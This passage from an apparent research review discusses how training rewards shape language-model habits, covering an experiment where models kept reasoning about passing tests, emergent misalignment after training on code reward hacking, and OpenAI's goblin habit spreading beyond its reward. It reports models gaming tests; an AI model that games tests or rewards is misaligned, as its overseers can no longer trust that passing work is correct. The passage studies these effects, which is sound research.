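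The answers in both training sets were honest, so a correctness gate would have accepted every example. But in about 32% of the reasoning samples, the model stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it noted that a test was wrong. The researchers conclude that training reinforced this attention to tests along with the honest answers.

The effect depended on the model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less after training on these examples, though still more than if the instruction had stayed in. Azarbal and colleagues used supervised training on selected answers, and they do not think this method explains why leading models hack. Commenters suggested training on the answers without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning caused the effect, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable.

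Another commenter questioned how far the result supports Turner's theory. The experiment shows that a model becomes more likely to repeat the kind of reasoning in its training examples. Turner's theory is about the hidden computation that produced the words, and training could make the same words more likely through a different computation.

### Rewarded habits that spread

A model that learns to cheat on code might also behave worse elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a test of this on a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking in code. The model scored 0% on the paper's main test of misaligned answers, the same as a comparison model not trained on those examples. However, an internal feature that the researchers associate with toxic characters became more active as the model answered the test questions, which is evidence of a wider change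 inside the model.

The evidence of spread is clearer for a harmless habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it had added to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

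The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt asked for this personality, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. An equal proportional rise can still be small in absolute terms. For example, if mentions double in both settings, they might go from 10% to 20% of answers with the prompt and from 0.1% to 0.2% without it.

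The habit could also spread through data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, and explains that reusing a model's outputs as training examples can strengthen such a habit. The company retired the Nerdy personality and removed the reward in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. OpenAI had to instruct its coding tool, Codex, not to mention them.

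OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reward, so its account doesn't show how much of the spread came directly from reinforcement learning and how much from reused outputs. Both routes are a problem for designers, because restricting an auxiliary reward to certain prompts does not confine what the model learns to those prompts, and outputs the reward shaped stay in the data for later models even after the reward is removed.

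### Equal scores with and without shaping

None of these experiments trained systems with and without shaping to the same true return and then compared them in new situations. The CoinRun agents had no shaping, and OpenAI had no matched model without the goblin reward. Azarbal and colleagues compared models trained only on honest answers, but those models differed in whether their training prompts kept the instruction to pass the tests, not in whether they had an auxiliary reward.

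The keys-and-chests maze would suit such a comparison. Researchers could train one group of agents with a reward for chests alone and another with an added reward for keys until both groups opened equally many chests, then test them in mazes with more keys than they need. Agents without the added reward already collect useless keys, so the test would measure whether the shaped agents collect more. A third group could receive the key reward as a potential, to show whether policy invariance affects what agents pursue.

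The answer depends partly on how much a system's training history matters for a given score. The groups should behave alike if learning tends towards the simplest policy that earns the reward, but they may differ even after the aid is removed if early habits persist. There is less reason to expect a systematic difference where shaping acts only as a baseline in the policy update. As a related test, one commenter on the perfect-labels experiment proposed continuing with ordinary reinforcement learning while filtering out all hacks, to see whether the hacking habit persisted.

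Researchers would need many training runs in each group. In CoinRun, an agent that seeks coins and one that runs to the right could have training scores less than one percentage point apart, so two groups with nearly equal scores could differ in their goals for reasons unrelated to shaping.
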